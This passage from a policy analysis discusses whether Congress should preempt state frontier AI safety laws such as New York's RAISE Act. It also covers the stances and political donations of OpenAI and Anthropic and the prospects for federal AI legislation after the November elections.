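That is a reason for Congress to pass a strong law before canceling state laws. If it canceled them first, developers would have no frontier safety duties in the United States beyond promises such as the Accord and whatever is in the unpublished review framework. States can also respond faster. New York's lawmakers, for example, proposed changes to the RAISE Act before it took effect. Trahan's floor seems the best compromise, though companies would in practice have to follow the strictest state's rules, and New York's new bill would make that more expensive.

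### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Anthropic and OpenAI both want a federal law, but they have treated state laws differently. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's governor signed it, and Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It later softened its position, and both companies supported the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025.

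OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing sides in elections. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president, personally donated to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national framework for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and opposes pre-empting state AI laws without a strong federal standard.

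### Prospects after the November elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. But Trahan was still rewriting the bill when the month ended. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The new Congress will be friendlier to state AI laws. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before developers release the riskiest models (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

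Passing a federal law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. New York's law, meanwhile, takes effect on 1 January.
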